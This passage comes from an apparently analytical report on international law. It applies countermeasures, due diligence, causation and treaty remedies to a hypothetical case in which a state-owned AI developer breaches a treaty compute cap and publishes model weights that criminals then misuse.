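- State C takes down the page itself because State B asked it to, and relies on State B's right. Jackson and Paddeu call this a proxy countermeasure.

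State C may lawfully suspend the landing rights only if states that are not injured may take countermeasures. Even then, it could use the suspension only to seek what it may claim under Article 48.

It is probably lawful for State C to assist with a lawful countermeasure by State B. Under Article 16, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another to commit a wrongful act, and a lawful countermeasure is not a wrongful act. Canada rejects collective countermeasures but accepts assistance at the injured state's request, provided that the injured state makes the decisions.

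Jackson and Paddeu still doubt that outsiders may help, because the law barely tolerates countermeasures and reserves them for states with a particular connection to the breach. In an example they borrow from criminal law, a mother might be allowed to divert a runaway train from her daughter even if it kills two strangers, but it doesn't follow that a passer-by may help her. The comparison seems strained, since the two strangers are innocent and State A has broken a treaty. Dias thinks outsiders may help as long as the help doesn't break some other rule.

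State C might not meet that condition. If it knows about weaknesses in Helix's servers from a confidential security agreement with State A, telling State B about them would breach the agreement. State C would also be responsible if State B's countermeasure turned out to be unlawful and State C had known the relevant facts. And if State C's engineers carried out an essential part of the operation, a court might treat it as a joint operation, and State C would then need its own right to take part.

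Acting as a proxy has the weakest legal basis. Costa Rica's 2023 statement would allow it, but Jackson and Paddeu find no support for it in general international law. State C owes State A respect for its sovereignty, and State B can't release State C from that duty. Similarly, if a builder breaks a contract with one customer, that customer can't authorise a second customer to stop paying the builder.

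Supporters point out that a state under armed attack can ask others to fight for it. Jackson and Paddeu reply that every state has a legal interest in the ban on force, so the victim's request limits a right its allies already have. State B could also hire a private company to take down the page. The company owes State A no duty to respect its sovereignty, but its conduct would count as State B's.

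State C could come close to the same result by lending its cyber unit to State B. Under Article 6, the unit's conduct is attributed to State B and not to State C if the unit exercises State B's governmental authority and works under State B's exclusive direction. Governments rarely give up that much control over a cyber unit, and State A might not believe that State C had done so.

### If State C is injured after all

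If the compute cap is an interdependent obligation and the breach was serious enough to injure every party, State C needs none of these arguments and can suspend the landing rights under Article 49, on the usual conditions. It could also run a joint operation with State B, or act while Helix was still training, before State B had lost anything. The dispute over Article 54 therefore matters less for a strict cap between rival AI powers than for something like an accident-reporting rule.

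But a tribunal could reject State C's argument about interdependence. If it decided that the cap was only a common safety rule, and that Article 48 states may not take countermeasures, State C would have to restore the landing rights and compensate State A for the airline's losses. Even if State C won, it would have to match its response to its own injury, so it couldn't justify that response just by citing the $250 million that State B's banks lost.

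State C would do best to start with retorsion and help for State B, and to keep the suspension of landing rights under the airline treaty in reserve. If it suspends them, it should plead its own injury first and the general interest only as an alternative.

### What would settle the question

A judgment of the International Court of Justice would do most to settle whether states that are not injured may take countermeasures. State A might sue State C over the landing rights, and State C would defend its action as a countermeasure. The judges could still avoid the question by finding that State C was injured or that its response was disproportionate. The best test would be a case in which the claimant had plainly broken an obligation owed in common, the respondent had plainly broken a treaty in reply, and nobody could call the respondent injured. The Court's November ruling for The Gambia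 doesn't settle the question, because it concerned what a state that is not injured may claim in court. Even if the Court allowed such states to take countermeasures against genocide, State A would argue that a computing limit is different.

State practice could settle the question more slowly. The most persuasive evidence would be governments from several regions suspending a treaty that clearly binds them, saying openly that they were taking a countermeasure in the common interest, and meeting little protest from states other than the target. If the EU confiscated Russia's reserves and gave that explanation, the claim would be open but would come from only one region. Clear statements from the United States and the United Kingdom would also help, as would a change of position by China or Brazil. The International Law Commission may collect some of this evidence in its new project on obligations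 erga omnes.

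## When only a failure of due diligence can be shown

In the variant of the worked case where the ministry only ignored two warnings about Helix, State A's wrongful act is its own failure to restrain the company. State B's banks lose as much as in the main case, but State B may recover much less, or nothing.

State B doesn't have to show that Helix's conduct counts as State A's. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice gave the example of a state that fails to take the legal measures needed to limit emissions from private companies. Columbia Law School's *Doing the utmost* (2025) explains that the companies' conduct doesn't have to be attributed to such a state, because the state is responsible for its own failure to regulate them. State A would likewise be responsible for failing to regulate Helix, provided it had a duty to keep Helix under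 the cap.

### Where the duty comes from

Due diligence is the care a state must take to prevent harm by people or companies it doesn't direct. The 2025 opinion treats it as a standard for judging how well a state performs some other obligation, and Columbia Law School concludes that it isn't an obligation in its own right. State B therefore has to name an obligation that required State A to take care, rather than just accuse it of carelessness.

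The AI treaty may impose obligations of result, which a state meets by achieving an outcome, or obligations of conduct, which it meets by making a proper effort. If State A had promised that no uninspected run above the cap would take place on its territory, Helix's run would put State A in breach however hard the ministry had tried to stop it. Governments seldom promise that much about private companies, and courts may read even quite firm wording as a duty to make an effort.

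The law of the sea convention, for example, requires states that sponsor deep seabed contractors to "ensure" that the contractors follow the rules. Nauru wanted to sponsor a private company's exploration of the seabed, but worried that it couldn't afford the damages if something went wrong. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that the duty to ensure is a duty of conduct, which means a sponsor must do its utmost to make the company comply. This includes passing laws and enforcing them, and a contract with the company isn't enough. A sponsor that has done all this owes nothing if the company causes damage, even if the company can't pay. The Chamber recognized that victims could go uncompensated and suggested a trust fund.

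The Chamber also wanted to prevent companies from seeking out lenient "sponsoring States of convenience", so it held that rich and poor sponsors have broadly the same responsibilities. AI developers could similarly seek out a lenient host state.

If the treaty says nothing about private developers, State B could rely on customary law instead. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice recognised that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, notes that many governments now cite this rule in their statements on cyberspace. State B would argue that State A let Helix's servers distribute software that criminals used to rob banks. This argument is vulnerable because publishing software doesn't obviously violate another state's rights, and the criminals may have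 robbed the banks from outside State A. The International Court of Justice (2007) also declined to decide whether states have a general duty to stop others from acting against international norms. For these reasons, State B is much safer with a treaty clause that covers private developers.

### What the ministry knew

That 2007 judgment is the leading authority on duties to prevent. It concerned the massacres at Srebrenica in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. The International Court of Justice held that the killings were genocide but weren't attributable to Serbia. It then asked whether Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide.

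A state must act once it learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of one, even if it isn't certain that the crime will happen. This standard was decisive in the Srebrenica case. Serbia wasn't guilty of complicity, because nobody had proved that its leaders knew a genocide was coming, but they could hardly have been unaware of the danger. On 14 July a European Union negotiator, Carl Bildt, told President Milošević of his serious concern and pressed for access to the people of Srebrenica. An American general later testified that Milošević had admitted warning the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, against the operation, though Milošević denied saying so.

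The two warnings put State A in a similar position. State B doesn't have to prove that anyone at the ministry believed them, or even opened the letters. Without the warnings, State B would have a harder case. The duty that Druzin and colleagues propose would arise as soon as experts thought the probability of disaster was above zero, but the Srebrenica test requires a serious risk.

State B can also prove knowledge by inference. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania denied knowing that the mines were there. The Court held that controlling a territory doesn't prove that a government knows what happens there or shift the burden of proof. But since a foreign state can't easily collect evidence inside the country, the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and naval experts reported that its lookouts would have noticed the minelaying,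 so the Court concluded that Albania must have known. State B could build a similar case from chip imports, the datacenter's power use and the dates of the inspectors' letters.

How much a government should know is still unsettled. *La diligence due en droit international* (Ridings, 2024) points out that the word "knowingly" in the English text of the *Corfu Channel* rule has no equivalent in the French. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (Oyarzábal, 2026) argues that better technology raises the threshold of what a state ought to know. A government that already meters every large datacenter would struggle to claim that it did not know about a training run.

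### What the ministry could have done

A state only has to use the means it has. In the Srebrenica case the International Court of Justice looked at how far Serbia was from the events, its links with the people committing the crimes, and the limits that international law placed on what it could do. Serbia had closer political, military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the Genocide Convention had, so the Court expected more of it.

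State A's majority ownership of Helix is good evidence that it could have stopped the company, for instance by replacing the board, even though ownership doesn't make Helix's conduct attributable to State A. State A also has regulators and police, and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that a company can comply with a government order within hours.

State A might argue that no statute allowed it to halt a training run. Britain made a similar argument in the *Alabama* arbitration, but the arbitrators held that inadequate legal powers didn't excuse a failure of due diligence. They also thought the care required should be proportional to the risk. According to Columbia Law School, the Court now expects states to address climate change through a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and to be vigilant enough to make it work. If judges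 applied that standard to AI, a ministry that left two warnings unanswered would fail it.

A small state that had only rented out land for a datacenter would have a better defence, because it might employ nobody who could understand the inspectors' report. Oyarzábal thinks each state's capabilities should be taken into account, and also raises the role of international cooperation for states that can't manage alone. If the small state had turned down an offer of help from State B's experts, its lack of expertise would be a much weaker excuse.

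### When the breach begins

Suppose the first warning letter reached the ministry a month before Helix's run passed the cap, and the second came ten days before Helix published the weights. Under Article 14(3) of the ILC Articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, so State A was not yet in breach when it ignored the first letter.

For that first month, State A has a duty to act but hasn't yet breached it. The International Court of Justice said that a state that does nothing to prevent a genocide commits no breach if the genocide never happens. If Helix had abandoned the run for lack of money, State A would have avoided a breach only by luck. During the month, States B and C can protest and use retorsion, but they can't take countermeasures.

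Once the run passes the cap, State A is in breach for as long as Helix keeps training and State A fails to do what it can. The Commission's commentary cites the *Trail Smelter* case, where the breach lasted as long as the smelter kept polluting. Publication is a separate event and less likely to be a continuing breach. A footnote in the commentary discusses a very similar case, a duty to prevent the publication of information, and suggests that the breach may not continue, because publication defeats its whole purpose.

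Negotiators can close the gap before the event by adding duties that a state can breach even if the event never happens. A treaty might require every party to license large training runs, or to send its own officials to the developer within 48 hours of an inspector's warning. Under the 48-hour rule, State A would be in breach on the third day, when the run was still below the cap and there was plenty of time to stop it.

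A court could also create a specific duty during the dispute. In 1993, two years before Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice issued interim orders in Bosnia's case. One required Serbia to ensure that any organisation subject to its "influence" didn't commit genocide, including groups whose conduct Bosnia might never be able to attribute to Serbia. In 2007 the Court found that Serbia had disobeyed, which was a breach in its own right. If a court had jurisdiction over the AI treaty, State B could ask for a similar order covering Helix while the run was still going.

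### A breach without compensation

Serbia argued that it had been powerless to prevent the massacres. The International Court of Justice thought it irrelevant to the question of breach whether Serbia's efforts would have succeeded. Several states acting together might prevent a genocide that none of them could prevent alone, so each has to try. Serbia had done nothing, and the Court held that it had breached its duty to prevent genocide.

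Compensation depended on whether the judges could conclude "with a sufficient degree of certainty" that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. They couldn't, because nobody had shown that the Bosnian Serb leaders would have listened. Bosnia received a declaration that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, but no money. The Court also declined to order guarantees of non-repetition, but it told Serbia to hand over suspects, including Mladić, because it was still failing to do so. Serbia arrested him in 2011.

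If a court applied this test to State A, State B would have to prove that a timely order to Helix would almost certainly have prevented publication. The test is hard on victims. Because the ministry never gave Helix an order, nobody knows how Helix would have reacted to one.

The Court's caution has some merit, though, because without a demanding test of causation, a government that failed to answer a letter could owe as much as one that planned the crime. Helix is also a much easier case than the Bosnian Serb army, because a ministry that owns most of a company can stop it more reliably than a president can restrain another entity's generals during a war.

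### Governments that did pay

Albania had only failed to warn the British ships about the mines, but it had to compensate Britain in full. It owed £843,947: £700,087 for the destroyer *Saumarez*, which was beyond repair, £93,812 for damage to the *Volage*, and £50,048 for the dead and injured sailors. Causation was simple because a captain who hears that there are mines ahead will turn round, so the case would have met even the strict test from 2007.

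Uganda's case is the most useful precedent for State B. Its army had occupied Ituri, a district in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where rebel groups committed many atrocities. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that Uganda, as the occupying power, should have restrained those groups. When the court set the compensation in 2022, it reversed the burden of proof for Ituri, so Uganda had to show that a particular injury there did not result from its failure to meet its obligations as an occupier.

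The Court awarded $325 million: $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. The total also covers what Uganda's own soldiers did, so it isn't possible to say how much of it Uganda paid for failing to control the rebels.

State B would argue that the same rule should apply to State A, because State A has firmer control over its own territory than Uganda had over Ituri and holds the ministry's files. State A would answer that military occupation carries special duties, and that the Court in *Corfu Channel* refused to shift the burden of proof just because a state controls its territory. The Seabed Disputes Chamber also said that the causal link between a sponsor's failure and the damage can't be presumed. State A probably has the stronger argument unless the treaty reverses the burden.

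Investment tribunals have sometimes been more generous than the Court. In 1987 a shrimp farm in Sri Lanka was destroyed during an operation against Tamil rebels. The tribunal in *AAPL v. Sri Lanka* couldn't establish who had destroyed it, but found in 1990 that the government had neglected obvious precautions, such as asking the company to remove the employees whom officials suspected. The tribunal awarded the foreign shareholder $460,000, the value it put on the lost investment, although nobody had proved that the precautions would have saved the farm.

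### A 60 percent chance

Suppose that timely action by the ministry had a 60 percent chance of preventing publication. Suppose also that the criminals' acts don't break the chain of causation, so that the published weights account for $250 million of the banks' losses. What State A owes then depends on which causal test the court uses:

| Test | 40% chance | 60% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
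| Action would almost certainly have worked | Nothing | Nothing | Probably $250 million |
| Action would more likely than not have worked | Nothing | $250 million | $250 million |
| State A pays for the lost chance | $100 million | $150 million | $237.5 million |

The top row applies the Srebrenica test. The middle row applies the balance of probabilities, which investment tribunals generally use to decide disputed facts. The bottom row multiplies the loss by the probability that due diligence by State A would have prevented it.

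Arbitrators have sometimes awarded compensation for a lost chance. In 1963 an arbitrator awarded the Canadian company Sapphire $2 million for losing the opportunity to find oil in Iran, although nobody knew whether there was any. In *Bilcon v. Canada*, investors claimed over $400 million because a flawed environmental review had blocked their quarry. The tribunal wasn't convinced that a fair review would have approved the quarry, but in 2019 it awarded them $7 million for the lost opportunity. It didn't calculate the award by multiplying the quarry's expected profits by the probability of approval, which weakens *Bilcon* as support for awarding $150 million. Neither dispute was between two states, and the Court didn't consider this approach when it ruled on Srebrenica.

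Human rights courts require less proof of causation from victims. A man in Turkey had attacked and threatened his wife and her mother for years before he killed the mother in 2002. In *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state is responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures that would have had a real prospect of changing the outcome. It awarded the wife €30,000 for her distress. Oyarzábal notes that the Inter-American Court presumes non-material damage in serious cases. A 60 percent chance is a real prospect, but these cases were not about financial losses such as a bank's.

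Paying for the lost chance is arguably the fairest approach. Suppose ministries in ten countries each ignored a warning in these circumstances, and an extra loss of $250 million followed each time. Timely action would have prevented about six of the ten losses, worth $1.5 billion. The ten governments would pay nothing under the near-certainty test and $2.5 billion under the more-likely-than-not test. Only under the lost-chance test would they pay the $1.5 billion that their inaction cost, though each victim would receive either more or less than it lost because of the failure.

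On Oyarzábal's reading of the 2025 climate opinion, the standard of causation may vary with the rule broken. State B could argue for a lower standard here, because a duty to make an effort means little if the victim is compensated only when success was nearly guaranteed. No court has yet adopted that argument for a duty to restrain a private company, so State B should concentrate on the facts. If it could show that Helix had obeyed every previous instruction, that only four employees had access to the weights, and that the ministry could have cut off the datacenter's power, the estimated chance that diligence would have succeeded might rise from 60 percent toward 95 percent.

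### The two claims compared

The table sets out what changes between the main case and the variant:

| | State A ordered publication | State A failed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| What State B must prove | That the ministry instructed, directed or controlled the publication | That State A had a duty to restrain Helix, knew or should have known of the risk, and didn't use the means it had |
| What must stop | Any continuing run or publication | State A's inaction. It must use its powers against a continuing run or publication, but needn't guarantee success |
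| What State A might have to guarantee | That no ministry will order another such run, with inspections to check | That officials will license large runs and answer warnings by a deadline |
| What State A must compensate | $250 million | Nothing, $150 million or $250 million at a 60 percent chance |
| What countermeasure is proportionate | A response to a deliberate breach, such as withholding the 20,000 promised chips | Usually something milder, such as suspending the exchange of cyberattack data until the ministry acts |

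State A's duty to stop changes least. Whether or not State A gave the order, it can halt an unfinished run, and States B and C can demand that it do so. They may even get more useful guarantees in the variant, because new procedures can keep a ministry from losing letters, while a ministry that breaks the rules on purpose could ignore its procedures too.

Countermeasures need more care, because negligence is normally less serious than a deliberate violation and the injury is harder to measure if the court might value it at zero. The injured state will also find it difficult to judge from abroad whether officials did enough. State A might later reveal that it had privately ordered Helix to stop three times, in which case there may have been no breach to justify a countermeasure. The injured state would therefore be sensible to ask in its demand letter what the ministry did after each warning.

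### Does the law reward keeping a distance?

The Srebrenica test restores much of the incentive for governments to keep their distance from developers, which a duty to regulate was supposed to remove. If State A's officials only hint at what they want, the worst outcome for State A may be a declaration that it should have been more careful, while a government that openly gives written orders owes $250 million. Distance might also weaken State A's duty to prevent, because that duty depends on influence, and a government with few links to a developer has less influence over it.

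On its own territory, however, a state's influence comes mainly from its power to make and enforce laws. State A would keep that power even if it sold its shares in Helix. Declining to look wouldn't remove the risk either, because the test includes what State A should have known. If State A later adopted the publication as its own, Article 11 could also make the publication attributable to it. In the Tehran embassy case, the Court treated the students' occupation as Iran's own act once Iran's government had endorsed it and kept it going.

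Hints are also riskier than they look, because a court can infer an instruction from circumstances. A ministry that holds weekly meetings with Helix, lends it chips and then ignores two warnings gives a court a lot of evidence for that inference. A government that gives no orders also can't be sure of getting the model it wants, or of keeping it away from rivals.

These replies work well for establishing a breach and requiring the state to end it, but less well for obtaining compensation. As long as a court might follow the Srebrenica test, a cynical government can expect to pay less for ignoring a developer than for directing one. A treaty could change that by reversing the burden of proof, or by making a state pay even when it was careful, as a few existing treaties do.

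### Pleading both claims

State B won't know at the start whether the ministry ordered the publication, so it should argue primarily that the publication is attributable to State A and, in the alternative, that State A failed to prevent it. Meetings, shareholdings and funding are evidence for both claims, because they may suggest that the ministry directed Helix and they also show that it could have stopped Helix. Even if State B wins on both claims, it can't collect more than its loss.

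Bosnia accused Serbia of committing genocide, of complicity in it, and of failing to prevent and punish it, and only the last accusation succeeded. But the International Court of Justice observed that Bosnia's requests for reparation, particularly for compensation, had assumed that the main accusations would succeed too. State B should therefore say separately what it wants for the failure to prevent, and bring evidence of what a timely order would have achieved. It could ask for $250 million, or for $150 million if the court is willing to compensate only the lost chance.

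Sometimes both claims are true. If the ministry ordered the training run and Helix then published the weights on its own initiative, only the run is attributable to State A. But State A would struggle to defend its lack of care over the publication, because it knew what Helix had built and had itself created the danger.

### The Commission's project on due diligence

In 2001 the International Law Commission left due diligence out of the ILC Articles and treated it as a matter for the primary rules. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, points out that the Commission had considered it as a possible secondary rule while drafting, and that several articles in the final text are based on primary rules.

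The International Law Commission returned to the subject in May 2025 and made Ridings, a New Zealand barrister and member of the Commission, special rapporteur, according to its online guide, *Due diligence in international law* (2026). Her 2024 proposal listed the development of artificial intelligence among the new fields where due diligence is relevant.

Her first report, dated March 2026, mostly collects material. The International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026) describes it as a review of terminology, earlier work and sources since the late nineteenth century, followed by a list of questions for the Commission to examine. The most important question for State B is whether states have a general duty not to let their territory be used to harm other states' rights and interests, or whether due diligence is only a standard attached to other obligations. Ridings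 (2026) put this question to a Cambridge audience that February, in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*. She thinks the climate opinion didn't expressly answer it beyond environmental harm. If the general duty exists, State B might have a claim against State A without any AI treaty.

Ridings has also pointed out that the Court called the standard for climate change "stringent" without explaining how a stringent standard differs from an ordinary one. She has asked whether due diligence brings fault back into the law of responsibility "through the back door", since the ILC Articles don't generally require a state to be at fault.

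The members debated the report in July. Oyarzábal praised it as a survey but wanted the next one to give states clearer guidance. He warned against treating environmental law as a template for other fields, because most of the detailed practice comes from environmental law and might not transfer well. The International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, had discontinued its own study group because it had no workable method for comparing fields. Oyarzábal was also unsure whether anyone could clearly separate the diligence that states owe from the diligence expected of companies. He agreed with Ridings that it was too early to decide whether due diligence is a primary or a secondary rule, though he noted that most states in the climate proceedings had linked it to primary obligations.

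The UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026) records that governments discussed the Commission's annual report in the General Assembly's legal committee from 26 October. The Commission has not yet adopted any text on due diligence, and its next session opens on 26 April 2027. If governments want to settle what they owe for a private AI developer's conduct before the Commission finishes, they will have to do so in a treaty.

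## Remedies written into the treaty itself

Governments negotiating an AI treaty can replace almost any of the general rules on breach, compensation and retaliation with rules of their own. Older treaties on trade, weapons and space have done this with mixed results.

### What a special rule displaces

Under Article 55, special rules displace the ILC Articles only "where and to the extent that" they govern the point in dispute. According to the International Law Commission, a special rule on the same subject as an Article displaces it only if the two actually conflict or the parties meant one to exclude the other.

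The Commission gives the example of Neumeister, whom Austria had held too long before trial. The European Convention on Human Rights had one clause on compensation for unlawful detention and a broader one on compensation for any violation. In 1974 the European Court of Human Rights held that the first clause didn't displace the second.

In the 2025 climate case, the large emitters of greenhouse gases made a similar argument, that the Paris Agreement's arrangements for compliance and for "loss and damage" had replaced the general law of responsibility. The International Court of Justice rejected it, finding no sign that the parties had intended this. The court noted that several states had declared when they joined the climate treaties that the general rules still applied. State B could make the same declaration when it joins the AI treaty.

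If the treaty lets a council confiscate chips but doesn't mention money, State B keeps its claim to $250 million. The negotiators would have to make the treaty's remedies exclusive, or at least show that they meant to, to take that claim away.

Special rules can also change what counts as a breach. The Commission notes that a treaty might stop a state from pleading necessity, so the state could not excuse a breach by arguing that a rival was about to build a dangerous model first. A treaty could also treat every licensed developer as part of the state. But the parties cannot authorise anything that a peremptory norm forbids, even among themselves.

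### Suspending or ending the treaty

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also lets the parties suspend or end a treaty after a material breach, meaning an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The cap is plainly essential. Read literally, the definition depends on how important the provision is, not how bad the violation was, so even a run 2 percent over the cap might be a material breach.

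If all the other parties agree, they can suspend or end the treaty, either for everyone or only in their relations with State A. State B, as a specially affected party, can suspend the treaty between itself and State A without anyone's agreement. If the cap is an interdependent obligation, any party except State A can suspend its own compliance.

Suspension under Article 60 can resemble a countermeasure, but it applies only to the treaty that State A broke, while a countermeasure can involve any treaty with State A, such as the one on chip deliveries. A countermeasure also has to stop once State A complies, whereas parties that have ended a treaty don't have to revive it. Neither remedy cancels what State A already owes, so State B could end the treaty and still claim its $250 million.

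Termination can fail as a remedy because of timing. In the Danube case, Hungary gave six days' notice in May 1992 that it was ending the dams treaty. The International Court of Justice held that this was premature, since Czechoslovakia didn't break the treaty until it diverted the river that October. The Vienna Convention also normally requires three months' notice, and a training run could be over by then.

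### Trade: permission to retaliate

The World Trade Organization has the best-developed special rules. A member that loses a case first gets a reasonable period to change its law. If it doesn't, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate by suspending trade concessions, at a level equivalent to the trade it is losing.

The dispute over hormone-treated beef shows how this works. The European Communities lost in 1998 and kept their import ban. In 1999 arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate by up to $116.8 million a year, and it put 100 percent duties on goods such as Roquefort cheese. It lifted the duties in 2011, after Europe had opened a quota for hormone-free beef. Europe never dropped the ban, and American exporters received nothing for the sales they lost before 1999.

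That is normal at the WTO. The International Law Commission points out that "compensation" there concerns future conduct rather than past harm. The best-known exception is a 2000 ruling that an Australian leather company must repay a A$30 million subsidy in full. Neither government had asked for full repayment, and later panels didn't follow the ruling.

Copying the WTO's remedies would be a mistake for a compute cap. A beef ban does roughly the same damage every year, so the prospect of future retaliation gives the government a reason to lift it. Helix's run takes months, and the worst damage follows from a single publication. Under WTO-style rules, State A could finish the run, publish the weights, promise future compliance and pay nothing. The equivalence rule would still be useful, because an arbitrator who fixes the permitted retaliation in dollars protects State A from an excessive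 response.

### Chemical weapons: losing a vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapon and has a permanent body of inspectors, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Member states can restrict a violator's rights, recommend collective measures, and take the most serious cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. Investigators later found that its air force had kept using poison gas. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the treaty's organisation. No member had received such a sanction before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

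Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the suspension as largely symbolic, though it sent a political signal. Syria got its rights back on 9 July 2026, about a year and a half after the Assad government fell. The new authorities had opened undeclared sites to inspectors, and Naharnet reports that in May the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Little suggests that the suspension caused this change, since Assad kept those weapons hidden for as long as he was in power.

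A state willing to break a treaty over AI probably won't stop because it lost a vote in The Hague. The investigations are a better reason to copy this model than the votes are. State B's hardest task may be proving what happened inside Helix, and a finding by neutral inspectors would help it in any court, or in defending a countermeasure.

### The INF Treaty: accusation and exit

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty allowed inspections until 2001 and set up a commission where the two sides could discuss compliance, but it gave no one the power to decide a dispute.

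In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 it suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal under a separate clause. Russia suspended the treaty too. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited. Neither side paid reparation, and no tribunal ruled on the accusations.

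A compute cap between two rival AI powers could easily end in the same way. Suspending it is the obvious response to cheating, and the threat of suspension may deter some governments. But once a state carries out that threat, both sides are free to do what the treaty was meant to stop. State C, which has held back its own industry, might welcome that. State B would face more uninspected models and receive no money.

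### Space: paying for private operators

Space law is much more generous to victims. Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a state is internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. It must also authorise the company's activities and keep supervising them. A 1972 convention adds strict liability, so the launching state pays even if it was careful when its space object damages people or property on the ground, or an aircraft in flight. For damage in space, the victim has to prove fault.

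On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. The search and clean-up cost close to C$14 million, and Canada claimed about C$6 million of that from the Soviet Union. Although Canada didn't have to show that anyone had been careless, it received only C$3 million, which the Soviet Union paid in 1981 without accepting liability. Since the satellite belonged to the state, the case didn't test the rule on private companies.

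If the AI treaty had a similar clause, State B could claim $250 million whether the ministry had ordered Helix's run or ignored two warnings. State B would still have to deal with causation, because State A would blame the criminals. The 1972 convention covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property, and lawyers could argue for years about whether money stolen from an account counts as loss of property. An AI treaty should expressly cover financial loss from criminal use of published weights.

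The objection to strict liability is political. When governments accepted it for satellites, few countries could launch them and damage on the ground was unlikely. A government that hosts several large AI developers would be accepting much greater liability. It might agree only if the treaty capped the total or required developers to carry insurance.

### The draft treaty against superintelligence

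The draft published by If Anyone Builds It goes further than any of these models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a later version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants AI development halted.

Under Article I of the draft, each party promises that it "shall not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence, and that it "shall prohibit and prevent" such development within its borders. State A would break the first promise by ordering a forbidden run. It could break the second by having no law against such runs, even before anyone started one. A party that discovers a run above the limits must also report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the international agency's approval. This duty is a form of cessation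 written into the treaty, and it applies even if Helix acted alone.

A party accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 10 days for a reply, and Scher and colleagues think even 5 days may be too long for AI. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the executive council to step in. If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

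The surrender of hardware is more than State B could normally get under the general law, because a court might well decide that inspections were enough. But the list doesn't include compensation. State B would keep its general claim to $250 million, since nothing in the draft excludes it, but it would need to find a court to hear it.

In the earlier version, a council of 15 members decides by majority, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have guaranteed seats but no veto. In the later version, the council starts with only the United States and China, and every proactive decision needs consensus. The council could then never find against either country without that country's consent. This may be necessary to get both to join, but it means the procedure would be weakest against the two countries that could break the cap most easily.

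The later version also replaces "shall not develop" with "does not develop". Treaties normally use "shall" for duties, and softer verbs can suggest a political commitment rather than a legal one. The change might not matter in court, because in 2025 the International Court of Justice read "will" in the Paris Agreement as binding. Still, the new wording gives State A an argument it doesn't have under the earlier version.

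### Would Article XII be lawful?

Under Article XII of the draft, any party may take necessary and proportionate action to stop a state from developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, if there is credible evidence that the state is doing so or is about to. This may include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Force is a last resort, the attacker must publicly explain its aims, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

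The draft presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence. If milder measures had failed, State B could therefore bomb Helix's datacenter over a run meant only to produce a better coding assistant.

Article XII relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that threats from superintelligence may require pre-emptive action. But a training run is neither an armed attack nor an imminent one. Article 103 of the Charter gives members' Charter obligations priority over their other treaty obligations, so the parties can't widen the right of self-defence by agreeing among themselves.

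A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded is void under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, and the parties can't save the rest by cutting out the offending clause. If a court decided that Article XII of the draft authorised aggression, the compute limits could be void too. Judges would probably try to avoid this by reading Article XII as allowing only the force that the Charter already permits, in which case the article would add very little.

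The best defence is consent. A state can invite foreign troops onto its territory, and by joining the treaty State A arguably invites action against its own datacenters. The African Union's founding treaty similarly lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But the Union's members make that decision together, while Article XII lets each party decide alone. It is also doubtful whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government objects when the action happens. To justify its 1974 invasion of Cyprus, Turkey cited a treaty that Cyprus had signed in 1960, and the two countries still disagree about whether the treaty allowed it.

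Consent can't justify Protective Actions against countries that never joined, which Article XII also covers. It is also a weak justification for acting against a state that has withdrawn, though the draft expressly keeps such a state subject to Protective Actions.

Scher and colleagues defend the clause as honest. They argue that similar agreements leave the threat of force implicit, and that stating it openly strengthens deterrence and makes it possible to limit abuse. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that governments sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology, but they do not establish that doing so is lawful.

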